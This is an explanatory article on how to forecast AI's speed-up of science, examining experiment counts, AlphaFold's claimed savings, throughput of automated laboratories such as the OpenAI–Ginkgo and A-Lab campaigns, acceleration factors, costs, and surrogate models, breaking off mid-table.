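# Forecasting how far AI will speed up science through automated and simulated experiments

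## The claim, and what counts as an experiment

Forecasts of AI-accelerated science estimate how much faster research will go once AI systems do much of it. Some of the expected gain comes from AI systems reading, calculating and proposing hypotheses far faster than people can. The rest comes from experiments, which AI systems could run day and night in robotic laboratories. For some questions, a trained model could simulate the experiment and return an answer in seconds.

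Published forecasts differ widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. The research group Epoch AI predicted in *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025) a productivity gain of only 10 to 20% within research tasks.

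All three claims could be right, because they measure different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse count new technologies, feats of engineering and intellectual advances of every kind. Amodei means biology, and only after AI is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Epoch AI's figure is for a scientist completing a given task with an AI assistant, which is very different from a field making discoveries. In *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), researchers at MIT FutureTech accept the general direction of the bolder claims but call themselves "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of the speed-up.

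### From experiments to effects

Any forecast of this kind rests on a chain. Researchers run experiments, some of the experiments give valid results, some of the valid results add up to a discovery, and some discoveries change what people can do, as a drug or a material or a machine. Multiplying along the chain gives a rough formula:

practical effects per year = experiments per year × share valid × discoveries per valid result × share of discoveries put to use

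In an illustration with invented numbers, a field runs 1,000 experiments a year and 80% of them give valid results. Every 200 valid results yield one discovery, and one discovery in ten reaches use, which makes 0.4 practical effects a year. Automation then raises the number of experiments a hundredfold. Quality control slips, so only 40% give valid results, and each discovery now takes 2,000 valid results because researchers have already run the most promising experiments. If one discovery in ten still reaches use, the field produces 2 practical effects a year, five times as many as before from a hundred times as many experiments.

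The formula also leaves out the time spent waiting. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) trace the history of saquinavir, the first drug of its kind against HIV. Biologists had shown that the virus needs a certain enzyme to replicate, and in 1989 structural biologists published the enzyme's three-dimensional shape. Chemists designed molecules to fit it, and US regulators approved the drug in 1995, after animal studies and human trials. This took six years instead of the typical 10 to 15 because of emergency review procedures during the AIDS epidemic. Even if someone had obtained the enzyme's shape in an afternoon, the drug would still have needed the animal studies and human trials.

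Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, split the production of knowledge into stages and argue that AI helps some stages more than others. In their view, tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, help strongly with design, while tools that generate research questions help in subtler ways.

### The basic terms, in a bakery

Suppose a baker wants a better sourdough loaf, and each loaf takes five hours from mixing to tasting. Those five hours are the latency, the time from starting one experiment to having its result. With one oven, the baker can test 20 loaves a day. This is the throughput, the number of experiments completed per unit of time. Ten ovens raise the throughput to 200 loaves a day, but the latency is still five hours.

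This matters because the baker works in learning rounds, each a cycle of choosing a batch of recipes, baking it and using the results to choose the next batch. If a good loaf takes six rounds, the work takes at least 30 hours, however many ovens the baker has. Extra ovens shorten it only if the baker learns enough from bigger batches to need fewer rounds. Amodei concedes that biology has the same limit. He expects it to require some minimum number of slow iterations, along with a great deal of parallel work.

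The baker could also simulate the baking instead of using an oven. A simulation computes what a system would do from known equations, here the equations for heat and moisture moving through dough. If each simulation takes an hour, the baker might run a few thousand of them once and train a surrogate model on the results. A surrogate model, or emulator, learns from past simulations or experiments to predict new results much faster. In this case, it would predict a loaf's texture from its recipe.

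In an automated laboratory, machines carry out most of the physical steps. If the experiments test bread recipes, for example, the machines weigh, knead, bake and slice. A self-driving laboratory also has software that uses the last batch's scores to pick the next recipes. Experiments can then continue while the baker sleeps, but the dough still needs the same time to rise.

The share of latency that comes from people rather than nature varies by field. Hill and Stein find that structural biologists take a median of 11 months after collecting their data to deposit a finished protein structure. AI might shorten that kind of delay, but it could not shorten the time a cell culture takes to grow.

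### Four activities under one name

Scientists use the word "experiment" for physical trials, simulation runs, predictions from surrogate models, and AI training runs, so a forecaster who adds them together is combining different kinds of things.

Only a physical trial can reveal a cause that nobody thought to include in a simulation. If the flour is contaminated, the loaf comes out wrong even if the baker believed the flour was fine. But a trial tests only one set of conditions. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) point out in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* that even a very good crystal structure shows the main shape a protein takes inside a crystal, and the protein may take a different shape elsewhere.

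Running a simulation shows what follows from its equations, which can surprise the people who wrote them, but it cannot show that the equations omit something. For example, a simulation of bread baking that includes heat and moisture but not yeast cannot show that the yeast was dead.

A surrogate extrapolates from old cases to predict the result for a new one. Its predictions are often good enough to rank ten thousand candidates and discard most of them. But a million predictions from one surrogate provide much less evidence than a million independent observations, because any bias in the training data affects all of them, and only a measurement or a trusted simulation can expose it.

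Training an AI model happens entirely on a computer, but for a machine-learning researcher it is a real experiment, because the researcher directly observes how that model turns out with that data and method. If the model predicts something about proteins, though, the run provides no evidence about them until someone compares its predictions with measured proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI researchers often wait days for their experiments to finish. That is still short compared with animal studies, so a forecaster who sees AI research speed up should be cautious about assuming that medicine will speed up by the same factor.

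The bolder forecasts depend on these distinctions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that high-quality simulations could often replace physical experiments in fields such as biochemistry and materials science. This is part of its answer to the objection that laboratories will hold progress back. If simulations can do this, experiments become almost as abundant as computing power, but the number of laboratories would still matter if each important answer had to be confirmed by a physical trial.

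### How the unit decides the answer

Even within one kind of experiment, the choice of unit can outweigh every other assumption. ChEMBL is a public database of tests of whether small molecules bind to the proteins that drugs target. For the serotonin transporter, which many antidepressants act on, it holds 963 assays, each testing several compounds, and 16,113 results for individual compounds. If a laboratory ran the same number of assays but tested 1,000 compounds in each instead of 10, it could truthfully report a hundredfold increase in experiments by counting compound results, or no increase by counting assays.

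The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures that biologists have worked out by experiment, poses the same difficulty. Hill and Stein started with 234,092 deposits. Teams sometimes deposit hundreds of near-identical structures on one day, and keeping one from each such group left 171,605. The archive covers only about 130,000 unique protein structures.

Predictions widen the range further. The public AlphaFold database holds about 214 million predicted protein structures. In *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe*, Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2023) sorted the proteins into 52 million groups whose members share at least half their sequence. Further grouping by predicted shape reduces the total to 2.30 million, according to Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2024) in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. That is about a ninetieth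 of the original count, though part of the drop comes from excluding fragments and proteins that resemble no other.

AlphaFold's 200 million predictions look like a 1,500-fold increase over the 130,000 unique structures from experiments. DeepMind also gives a smaller figure: the database more than doubled the number of high-accuracy structures of human proteins.

### The AlphaFold count

The best-known attempt to convert AI output into laboratory work concerns these same predictions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment takes months to years and, by Hill and Stein's account, costs roughly $100,000 or more. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. In the terms above, it is a surrogate model, trained on the results of decades of experiments.

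MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods, "at the current rate", would have needed 80 years and 300 billion research-hours to match what AlphaFold did in one year. They give several caveats and don't show their calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's total of 300 billion hours for 200 million structures works out at 1,500 hours each, or about nine months of one person's full-time work. That is a moderate figure. Google DeepMind (2025) says a single structure often takes a year or more, and DeepMind has elsewhere put the total saving at "up to one billion years", which is five years per structure and nearly seven times MacAskill and Moorhouse's total.

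The 80-year figure is harder to reproduce. In *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*, RCSB PDB, the archive's American operator, counts 17,589 structures released in 2025. At that rate, 200 million would take more than eleven thousand years, so the 80-year figure must be based on a rate that keeps rising. If releases start at R a year and grow by a fraction g each year, the total after T years is R × ((1 + g)^T − 1) ÷ g, and setting the total to 200 million gives T. The table's growth rates for past periods come from the yearly releases in *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year*, kept by wwPDB, the international partnership behind the archive.

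| Assumed yearly growth in structures released | Years to reach 200 million |
|---|---|
| None | about 11,400 |
| 5%, the average from 2010 to 2024 | about 130 |
| 7.6%, the average from 2000 to 2024 | about 92 |
| 9% | about 80 |

Growth of 9% a year is a little faster than the long-run rate and nearly twice the recent one. The result is not absurd, but it depends on growth compounding for most of a century. It also requires 300 billion hours of work, which over 80 years would occupy about 1.9 million full-time researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the world's total at roughly ten million. At $100,000 a structure, the total cost is $20 trillion.

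Without AlphaFold, nobody was going to determine the structures of all known proteins by experiment. After half a century of work, biologists had experimental structures for less than 0.1% of them, and for only 8% of the 570,000 or so proteins in SwissProt, a catalogue that expert curators select for biological importance. The best evidence on whether AlphaFold replaced experiments comes from Hill and Stein, who find that structural biologists went on solving structures at almost the same rate once they had it. Many of them used the predictions as starting templates for their own experimental models. Hill and Stein add that habit and career incentives may partly explain why the rate changed so little, and that later models may yet replace the experiments.

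A prediction also contains less than an experiment does. Terwilliger and colleagues note that AlphaFold's predictions omit details drug designers care about, namely the small molecules that bind to a protein, chemical modifications of the chain, and the protein's surroundings. Even where AlphaFold reported very high confidence, 10% of the amino acids were more than two ångströms from their place in the experimental structure, a distance longer than a typical bond between carbon atoms. AlphaFold is also designed to give one shape per sequence (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024, *AlphaFold two years on*), although users can often get it to produce others.

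For several years, predictions in the AlphaFold database also carried over errors from old protein sequences. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025), in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, found that 631 of the 20,504 full-length human entries conflicted with newer versions of the sequences. The database's maintainers have since updated it to match the newer sequences, as Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*.

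A fairer equivalence count needs two more terms:

laboratory-years replaced = predictions × share that somebody would have determined × share of the experiment's information supplied ÷ experiments completed per year

Setting both shares to 1 gives 11,400 years again. Suppose, for illustration, that biologists would eventually have wanted only the SwissProt proteins that lacked a structure, about 0.26% of the total, and that a prediction supplies half of what an experiment would, which is an invented figure. At the 2025 rate, the answer falls to about 15 years. Most of that drop comes from the small share of structures biologists would have wanted, which doesn't depend on how good AlphaFold is.

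Even a perfect count of this sort would measure only the labour replaced and miss the value of structures that nobody would have paid for. Hill and Stein describe a laboratory that studied how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold's structure for Tmem81, a protein whose structure no one had solved, led the team to hypothesise that three sperm proteins act together, which it then confirmed by experiment. Hill and Stein also compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the unsolved group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the solved group, which is a substantial effect for one piece of software but a very different figure from 80 years. Early-stage drug research showed no such shift, though that estimate is noisy and misses whatever companies do not publish.

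### What a checkable forecast must settle

A forecast that AI will double the speed of structural biology by 2030 can't be scored until its author specifies the unit, baseline, field, date and data source. A version anyone could score is that the Protein Data Bank will release at least 35,000 experimental structures in calendar year 2030, by RCSB PDB's year-end count, compared with 17,589 in 2025.

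The unit here is a released entry, so several hundred near-identical structures from one team would all count. Counting distinct proteins instead would avoid this. The forecast of 35,000 is twice the 2025 figure, but releases were already growing by about 5% a year, and that trend alone would bring them to roughly 22,400 by 2030. The forecast is therefore 1.6 times what the trend would produce.

The hardest part of the century-in-a-decade claim to pin down is which fields it covers. MacAskill and Moorhouse mean an average over all of technology, and they say it could come true with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. Such an average needs weights, and there is no agreed way to weigh a theorem against a vaccine. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recommends choosing one technology,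 defining it concretely, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long it would take. It also warns against using gross domestic product instead, because even enormous growth in output might not establish whether a particular technology exists.

A forecast's date can be a calendar year or a period after some event. Amodei's 5 to 10 years run from the arrival of powerful AI, so two people could agree on every fact about biology in 2035 and still disagree about whether that period had begun. An author who dates a forecast from an event like this has to specify a test for whether it has happened.

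A forecast has to specify the data table that will decide it and the date on which to read that table, not just the archive, because the counts change. On 28 October 2025, the wwPDB table showed 14,584 structures released that year, about 3,000 fewer than the year-end count. The wwPDB also revises the counts for earlier years as it withdraws obsolete entries.

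## How many experiments an automated laboratory can run

The chain from experiments to effects starts with the number of experiments. For an automated laboratory, that number is a product of four factors:

usable experiments per day = samples in parallel × batches per day × share of time running × share of runs that yield usable data

Suppose an automated version of the bakery handles 40 loaves at a time (the numbers here are invented). The dough rises for three hours in one cabinet and bakes for one hour in a separate oven, so a new batch can start every three hours, although each loaf takes five hours from mixing to tasting. The bakery can therefore run eight batches a day, or at most 320 loaves. If the machines stand idle a quarter of the time, the total falls to 240. If the robot also drops or mislabels one loaf in ten, 216 usable results remain.

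A forecaster can work out the first two factors from the equipment. The number of samples in parallel is the capacity of the machine in the chain that holds the fewest, and the number of batches per day is 24 hours divided by the time a batch occupies the slowest machine. The other two factors can be found only from the logs of long runs.

The limiting factor depends on the design. A robot arm that handles one sample at a time, at human speed, can outdo a person only by working longer hours. *Infrastructure First* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arm, which tests water quality at a Chinese energy institute. It moves at about human speed and completes 40 to 45 tests a day, against 12 to 15 for a skilled person. At 25 to 30 minutes a test, the arm works about 19 hours a day and the person about six, so longer hours account for the whole threefold gain. Even if such an arm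 ran all 168 hours of the week, it could do at most 4.2 times the work of a person who works about 40. A larger gain would require faster steps or testing samples in parallel.

Laboratories that use plates with hundreds of tiny wells can run many samples in parallel. Breakdowns, noisy data and the need for people to prepare reagents limit them more often than the number of samples they can run at once.

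### The mobile robotic chemist

In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool reported using a robot to search for a better photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a chemical reaction. The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, carried vials between instruments and ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day.

Times Higher Education's *Robot scientist ‘works 1,000 times faster’ than human researchers* quotes the team's estimate that 50 such experiments might take a person 25 days, or half a day each. At that rate, a person would need 344 working days to do what the robot did in eight, which makes the robot 43 times as fast, though other baselines give very different ratios.

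| Baseline | Experiments per day | Robot's advantage at 86 a day |
|---|---|---|
| One person at half a day each, weekdays only | 1.4 | 60 times |
| One person at half a day each | 2 | 43 times |
| One chemist running ten reactions a day | 10 | 8.6 times |
| Ten people at half a day each | 20 | 4.3 times |
| Conventional robot filling one 96-well plate a day | 96 | 0.9 times |

The ten-a-day figure is Liu and colleagues' rough upper limit for organic synthesis by hand, and the team of ten and the conventional robot are illustrations. A fair comparison is with what the laboratory would have used without the new system. For a university group that is probably one or two people, but for a drug company it is the conventional robots it already owns.

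The Liverpool team estimated that its robot worked at 1,000 times human speed. Throughput accounts for a factor of 43. The remaining factor of about 23 presumably comes from the robot's software, which chose each batch based on earlier results and so avoided many useless experiments. The two gains need separate estimates because a laboratory can have one without the other.

### Recent systems

*Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides self-driving laboratories into two designs. Compact systems put every step inside one device, which makes them quick and easy to control but limits them to a narrow range of experiments. Station-based systems use robots to carry samples between separate instruments. They can handle more complicated work and are easier to expand, but they need more elaborate software and more ways of recovering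 from errors.

PoLARIS, a compact automated laboratory at North Carolina State University, makes nanoplatelets, which are sheet-like crystals billionths of a metre thick, and looks for lead-free recipes for ones that glow brightly. Each experiment takes place in a tiny droplet flowing through the device, which measures the product and passes the result to the software. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in one 12-hour campaign, or one every six minutes. The university also says that the laboratory "navigated through billions" of potential recipes, but that describes the size of the search space, and only 120 recipes count as experiments.

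AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is station-based. Robotic arms and pipettes move samples among more than 20 instruments, while AI agents plan the work, write the control code and schedule the machines. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its most complex job, storing data in DNA, takes more than 9,300 hardware steps. Counting that job as one experiment would make AutoDNA look extremely slow.

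AutoDNA's main throughput gain comes from keeping instruments busy. In a 2025 test, the scheduler merged similar procedures so that a multi-channel pipette could serve several tubes in a single motion, which cut the total time from 1,435 minutes to 399. The baseline was the same laboratory doing one job after another, so the test did not compare AutoDNA with a person. If a heater is occupied, the agents can rewrite the procedure to use a free thermal cycler. The version published in Nature in November 2026 ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026).

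The drug company Recursion, which photographs cells after treating them with different compounds, is at the high end of the scale. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* gives its capacity as up to 2.2 million experiments a week. Recursion's plates have 1,536 wells each, so if each well counts as an experiment, this is about 205 plates a day.

| System | What counts as one experiment | Reported figure | Rate per day |
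|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, Berkeley | One target compound attempted | 58 in 17 days | 3.4 |
| Mobile robotic chemist | One catalyst mixture tested | 688 in 8 days | 86 |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | One reaction recipe, usually in four copies | 36,000 in six months | about 200 |
| PoLARIS | One droplet | 120 in 12 hours | 240, if it ran all day |
| Recursion | One well | up to 2.2 million a week | up to 314,000 |

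The fastest system runs about 90,000 times as many experiments a day as the slowest, but most of that gap exists because the laboratories count different things as experiments. Baking a ceramic powder and identifying the product takes much more work than photographing a well. The rates are also hard to compare because the OpenAI and Ginkgo figure is a six-month average that includes delays, while the Recursion figure is a maximum. Multiplying a daily maximum by 365 will probably overestimate a laboratory's yearly output.

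### The protein-synthesis campaign

The campaign by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks is the most informative of these cases because they published enough detail to examine its parts. The campaign used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents, DNA and chemicals, without living cells. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, designed the mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots in Boston made and measured them. Each robotic cart holds one type of instrument, and a track carries plates between carts.

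OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that an automated lab tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, repeat that total but also count 29,527 recipes on 480 plates over the six learning rounds. Their figures for the individual rounds add up to 28,008. The robots usually made four copies of each recipe, so the campaign yielded almost 150,000 data points, and the number of experiments varies about fivefold depending on which total is used.

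The best recipe made a test protein for $422 a gram, about 40% less than the published benchmark of $698. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set that benchmark, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

Some of the saving came from elsewhere, though. Cell contents and DNA make up more than 90% of the benchmark's cost, and the campaign's standard protocol used less of both than the benchmark did. GPT-5 deserves credit for recipes that kept the yield high with these smaller amounts. Halfway through the campaign, Ginkgo's staff also improved the DNA and the cell contents, and the team gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the paper describing the benchmark. Performance jumped in the next round, but the results don't show how much each change contributed.

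The campaign also shows how much the share of usable data matters. In the first round, copies of the same recipe often differed by more than 40%. Staff diluted some ingredients so that the machines could dispense them accurately, and replaced others that were forming solids. The typical variation on a plate then fell to 17%. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so going from 40% to 17% reduces the error as much as running (40 ÷ 17)² = 5.5 times as many copies. A few weeks of work on the liquids can therefore reduce random error more than adding several robots to run extra copies.

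GPT-5's own mistakes had little effect by comparison. Software checked every design before the robots ran it, and Smith and colleagues found serious design flaws in only two of the 480 plates.

The final comparison with the benchmark used small tubes that people filled by hand. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in those tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because the plates let in less oxygen. Running many plate experiments is useful only if their results reliably predict what happens under the conditions that matter.

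### Reactions and learning rounds

The number of experiments a laboratory runs can't substitute for the number of learning rounds it completes, or vice versa. GPT-5 had only six learning rounds across 36,000 recipes. PoLARIS ran only 120 experiments in half a day, but it could have completed up to 120 learning rounds if its software updated after every droplet.

A simple formula gives the length of a campaign:

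campaign time = learning rounds × (time to design a batch + time to run it + time to prepare for the next)

Latency sets a minimum on how long a series of experiments takes. In the protein campaign, most plates incubated for 20 hours, so six rounds needed at least 120 hours, or five days. The campaign lasted six months, so this minimum was about 3% of the total. The rest of the time went on queues, preparing materials, buying new reagents and improving the process. Even the last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each.

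The rounds could be much faster. For example, if each round took two days, the same six rounds would take 12 days, which is 15 times faster, with no change to the biology. Ginkgo would have to prepare materials in advance and move plates through without queues, because adding wells would not shorten the rounds. The laboratory was already so busy at times that some incubations lasted 30 hours instead of 20.

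Running more reactions per round did not reliably lead to more progress either. The first round tested 7,502 recipes. The fourth tested 3,211 and did much better, though it also had the improved materials and tools. AutoDNA also needed few rounds. Its agents worked on making DNA with enzymes and raised the yield of each added letter from 93% to 98% in four rounds, but a fifth round made it slightly worse.

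### Choosing better experiments

The mobile chemist's leftover factor of 23 is the kind of gain that the acceleration factor measures. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, define it as:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs ÷ experiments the new method needs

The acceleration factor compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same target. If a baker choosing recipes at random needs 60 loaves to reach a score of 8 out of 10, and software choosing the recipes needs 10 loaves, the acceleration factor is 6.

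The enhancement factor instead compares the best results after the same number of experiments:

enhancement factor = new method's best result ÷ reference method's best result

If the software's best loaf after 10 tries scores 8 and the random baker's scores 6.4, the enhancement factor is 1.25. The factor cannot exceed the best possible score divided by the median score, so even excellent software has a low factor when most recipes are already good. This makes the factor a poor basis for comparing fields.

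A benchmark compares two campaigns, one with the new method and one with the reference. Some researchers run both physically, which captures real noise but requires more experiments. More often, researchers replay the search on a table of finished experiments, where they can look up results without running new ones. Others run the search on a computer model of the material.

Adesiji and colleagues found acceleration factors from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Acceleration tended to be greater when the search had more variables. Enhancement factors usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined, because even random search eventually finds good recipes. Most enhancement factors for a measured property were between 1 and 2. Values reached 23 in studies that counted how many good candidates they found, rather than measuring the quality of the best one.

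The median acceleration factor of 6 may overstate the advantage over human scientists. Only about 40% of the 111 self-driving laboratory papers in the review's search reported any benchmark, and researchers with disappointing results had less reason to run one. Most of the benchmarks also compared the software with random or evenly spaced experiments, which is not how scientists choose them. In a simple search for the best synthesis temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10, an acceleration factor of 1.3.

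The software did better against people when there were more variables. In a study the review describes, Shields and colleagues compared 50 expert chemists with an optimiser on a problem with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser's average had overtaken theirs by the fifteenth. The optimiser found the best possible conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

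The acceleration factor depends on the target as much as on the reference. Random search has an even chance of finding a recipe in the top fraction q after n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − q) experiments, which is 69 for the top 1% and 693 for the top 0.1%. Suppose, for illustration, that software needs 15 experiments to reach the first target and 25 to reach the second. Its acceleration factor is then 4.6 for the first and 28 for the second. The review lists a search for tough 3D-printed structures with a factor of 18 when the target was the best result from an evenly spaced grid, and 56 when it was the software's own best result.

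Leaving out start-up experiments can distort the acceleration factor even more. The review gives a factor of 37.5 for Smart Dope, a laboratory that makes light-emitting nanocrystals, because its software beat the best of 150 evenly spread experiments after four rounds (150 ÷ 4 = 37.5). But those 150 experiments also supplied the software's training data. Adding them to the software's four rounds gives 150 ÷ 154, or about 1. The higher figure is fair only if the laboratory will reuse the data for many later searches.

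For a search problem, the two gains multiply:

search speed-up = throughput ratio × acceleration factor

For the mobile chemist, multiplying 43 by the median factor of 6 gives about 260. If a human expert would have chosen experiments nearly as well as the software, the factor is 1.3 and the result is 56. Both factors in each product must use the same human baseline. The estimate should be reduced further for large batches, because software that chooses 1,000 experiments at once can't use the first result to pick the second.

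### Money, set-up time and breakdowns

Automated laboratories vary widely in price. The hardware for the water-testing arm cost about $10,000. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California spent $1 million on a system that isolates microbes from cattle, and runs it with one automation engineer and one microbiologist. In December 2025, Ginkgo installed a $47 million system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. PNNL says in *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026) that the aim is to let experiments keep pace with AI.

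The purchase price matters less as the number of experiments grows:

cost per experiment = yearly cost of equipment and staff ÷ experiments per year + consumables per experiment

Suppose a $47 million system lasts ten years, staff cost nothing, and each experiment uses $5 of consumables, such as reagents and plastic. Going from 200 to 20,000 experiments a day would cut the equipment cost per experiment from about $64 to 64 cents, and the total from about $69 to $5.64. The laboratory would then spend about $36 million a year on consumables, nearly eight times the yearly cost of the equipment. Smith and colleagues also report that reagents and consumables, not staff, dominate experimental costs in autonomous laboratories. A forecast of a hundredfold increase in experiments therefore needs to include a budget for consumables or a reason to expect much cheaper or smaller experiments.

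Throughput figures also leave out set-up time. The Liverpool team spent two years developing its robot. According to Chemistry World, it took one of those years to get the robot from failing several times a day to running for days at a stretch. Later copies should be quicker to build, but a forecaster can't assume that a laboratory will be productive from the day it is bought.

Long procedures are especially likely to fail because small failure rates compound. If each of n steps fails with probability p, a run has no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 9,300-step procedure like AutoDNA's, 91% of runs would finish without a failure if one step in 100,000 failed. That would fall to 39% at one in 10,000, and to almost none at one in 1,000. These rates are hypothetical, and real systems recover from many faults, but the calculation shows why a robot that works well in a ten-step demonstration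 may be useless for a long experiment.

How long repairs take matters as well:

share of time running = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

At the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, jammed racks and spilled samples can halt work overnight. The system then alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely and try to fix the problem. If a laboratory ran for 18 hours between failures and each failure stopped work for six hours until someone arrived, it would run 75% of the time. Fixing each fault remotely in half an hour would raise that to 97%. Better AI could help a good deal by diagnosing faults and restarting machines, but broken parts would still need to be replaced.

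### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab is also the best example of why results should be checked before they are counted. It mixes and bakes ingredients to make inorganic powders, then scans the product with X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) presented it as a way to make new materials as fast as computers could propose them. The abstract, as reproduced by the literature service QxMD, reports 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days of continuous operation. That is 2.4 compounds a day and a success rate of 71%.

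Outside researchers disputed both what the compounds were and whether they were new. The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compares the measured pattern with the one expected for the target. But different structures can give very similar patterns, particularly in a powder that contains several substances. For example, if two metals share positions at random instead of alternating in order, the pattern may differ by only a few weak peaks. The ordered version might be a new compound even though chemists have known the random one for decades.

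Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged both concerns in *Author Correction*. They rechecked the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers examined the new analysis. Briefly's summary of the notice, *Author correction*, says the team confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and removed the other four from its count as inconclusive. The correction also explained that "novel" had meant new to the platform that predicted the materials, not necessarily new to science.

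Even after the correction, the laboratory had 36 confirmed compounds, or 2.1 a day, which is a good result for a robot working largely alone. The claim that the materials were new held up less well. A forecaster who counted 41 new materials as discoveries would have assumed a novelty that the experiment never established, and that error would have been far larger than including the four doubtful compounds.

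Checking results also takes time. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 samples a day and an expert needs an hour to verify each one. Five experts working eight hours a day can verify only 40, so doubling the number of robots would not increase the number of verified results. Automated analysis could remove that limit, but the A-Lab's original claims also relied on automated analysis.

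## What a learned surrogate saves

Even in a fully automated laboratory, every experiment uses materials and takes time. A surrogate model can predict the results of similar experiments in seconds at almost no cost, but somebody first has to pay for the experiments or simulations it learns from. The saving therefore depends on how often researchers then use the model.

### Building one

At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers crush a small fuel capsule, and physicists work out the conditions inside by comparing the spectrum of X-rays it gives off with simulated spectra. Each simulation takes about 20 minutes. Kasim, Watson-Parris and colleagues (2021) built surrogates for this simulation and nine others using a method they call DENSE, described in *Building high accuracy emulators for scientific simulations with deep neural architecture search*.

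The first step is to choose the inputs and the range of each. The X-ray simulation has ten inputs and outputs a spectrum of 250 points. The next step, running the simulation on a sample of inputs, takes the most computing time. Kasim and colleagues ran it 14,000 times with random inputs.

They then divided the runs into three groups. Half were for training, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network until its predictions come close to the simulated spectra. Another 21% were for validation, which means comparing network designs and favouring those that best predict unseen runs. The last 29% were for testing. These runs played no part in building the surrogate, so the errors on them show how well it will do on new inputs from the same ranges, but not on inputs outside those ranges.

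After that, the surrogate is ready for queries. The same steps work for physical experiments, except that each training example requires running one.

### Four kinds of surrogate

A Gaussian process predicts a new result from known ones, giving more weight to those with similar inputs. Each prediction comes with a standard deviation, which grows with distance from the known results. If a baker has tested doughs with 70% and 75% water, the prediction for 72% will have a much smaller standard deviation than the prediction for 90%. Gaussian processes can work with a few dozen results, but in the standard version the computation grows with the cube of the number of results, so ten times as many take a thousand times as long.

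Neural emulators like DENSE handle large datasets and outputs such as images better. *Opportunistic Emulation of Computationally Expensive Simulations via Deep Learning* (2021) notes that neural networks can handle many inputs and outputs directly, without a compression step that usually reduces accuracy. DENSE beat every older technique that Kasim and colleagues tried on all ten simulations. An ordinary neural network gives no margin of error. DENSE estimates one by sampling several network designs and measuring how far their predictions differ, but this spread is sometimes smaller than the real error.

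Interatomic potentials predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. They replace density functional theory (DFT), the standard way of calculating these from the behaviour of electrons. "Universal" potentials cover most of the periodic table and need very large datasets. In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) trained a family of them at Meta on about 500 million atomic structures. A single potential normally gives no margin of error, but users can estimate one by running a committee of several potentials and seeing how much their predictions differ. *ILMlip* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) reports that a committee of five multiplies the computation needed for every simulation step by five.

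Learned weather models predict the atmosphere's state a few hours ahead from its current state, then repeat the process from their own prediction. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1980 to 2016. The model adds random noise to each forecast, so running it many times gives a range of outcomes. In tests on 2020 weather, the width of this range was close to the size of the actual errors.

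| Kind of surrogate | Training data | Estimate of its own error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Typically dozens to a few thousand runs | Standard deviation with every prediction |
| Neural emulator | 39 to 14,000 runs in the DENSE cases, including those held out | Only if designed in, and sometimes too small |
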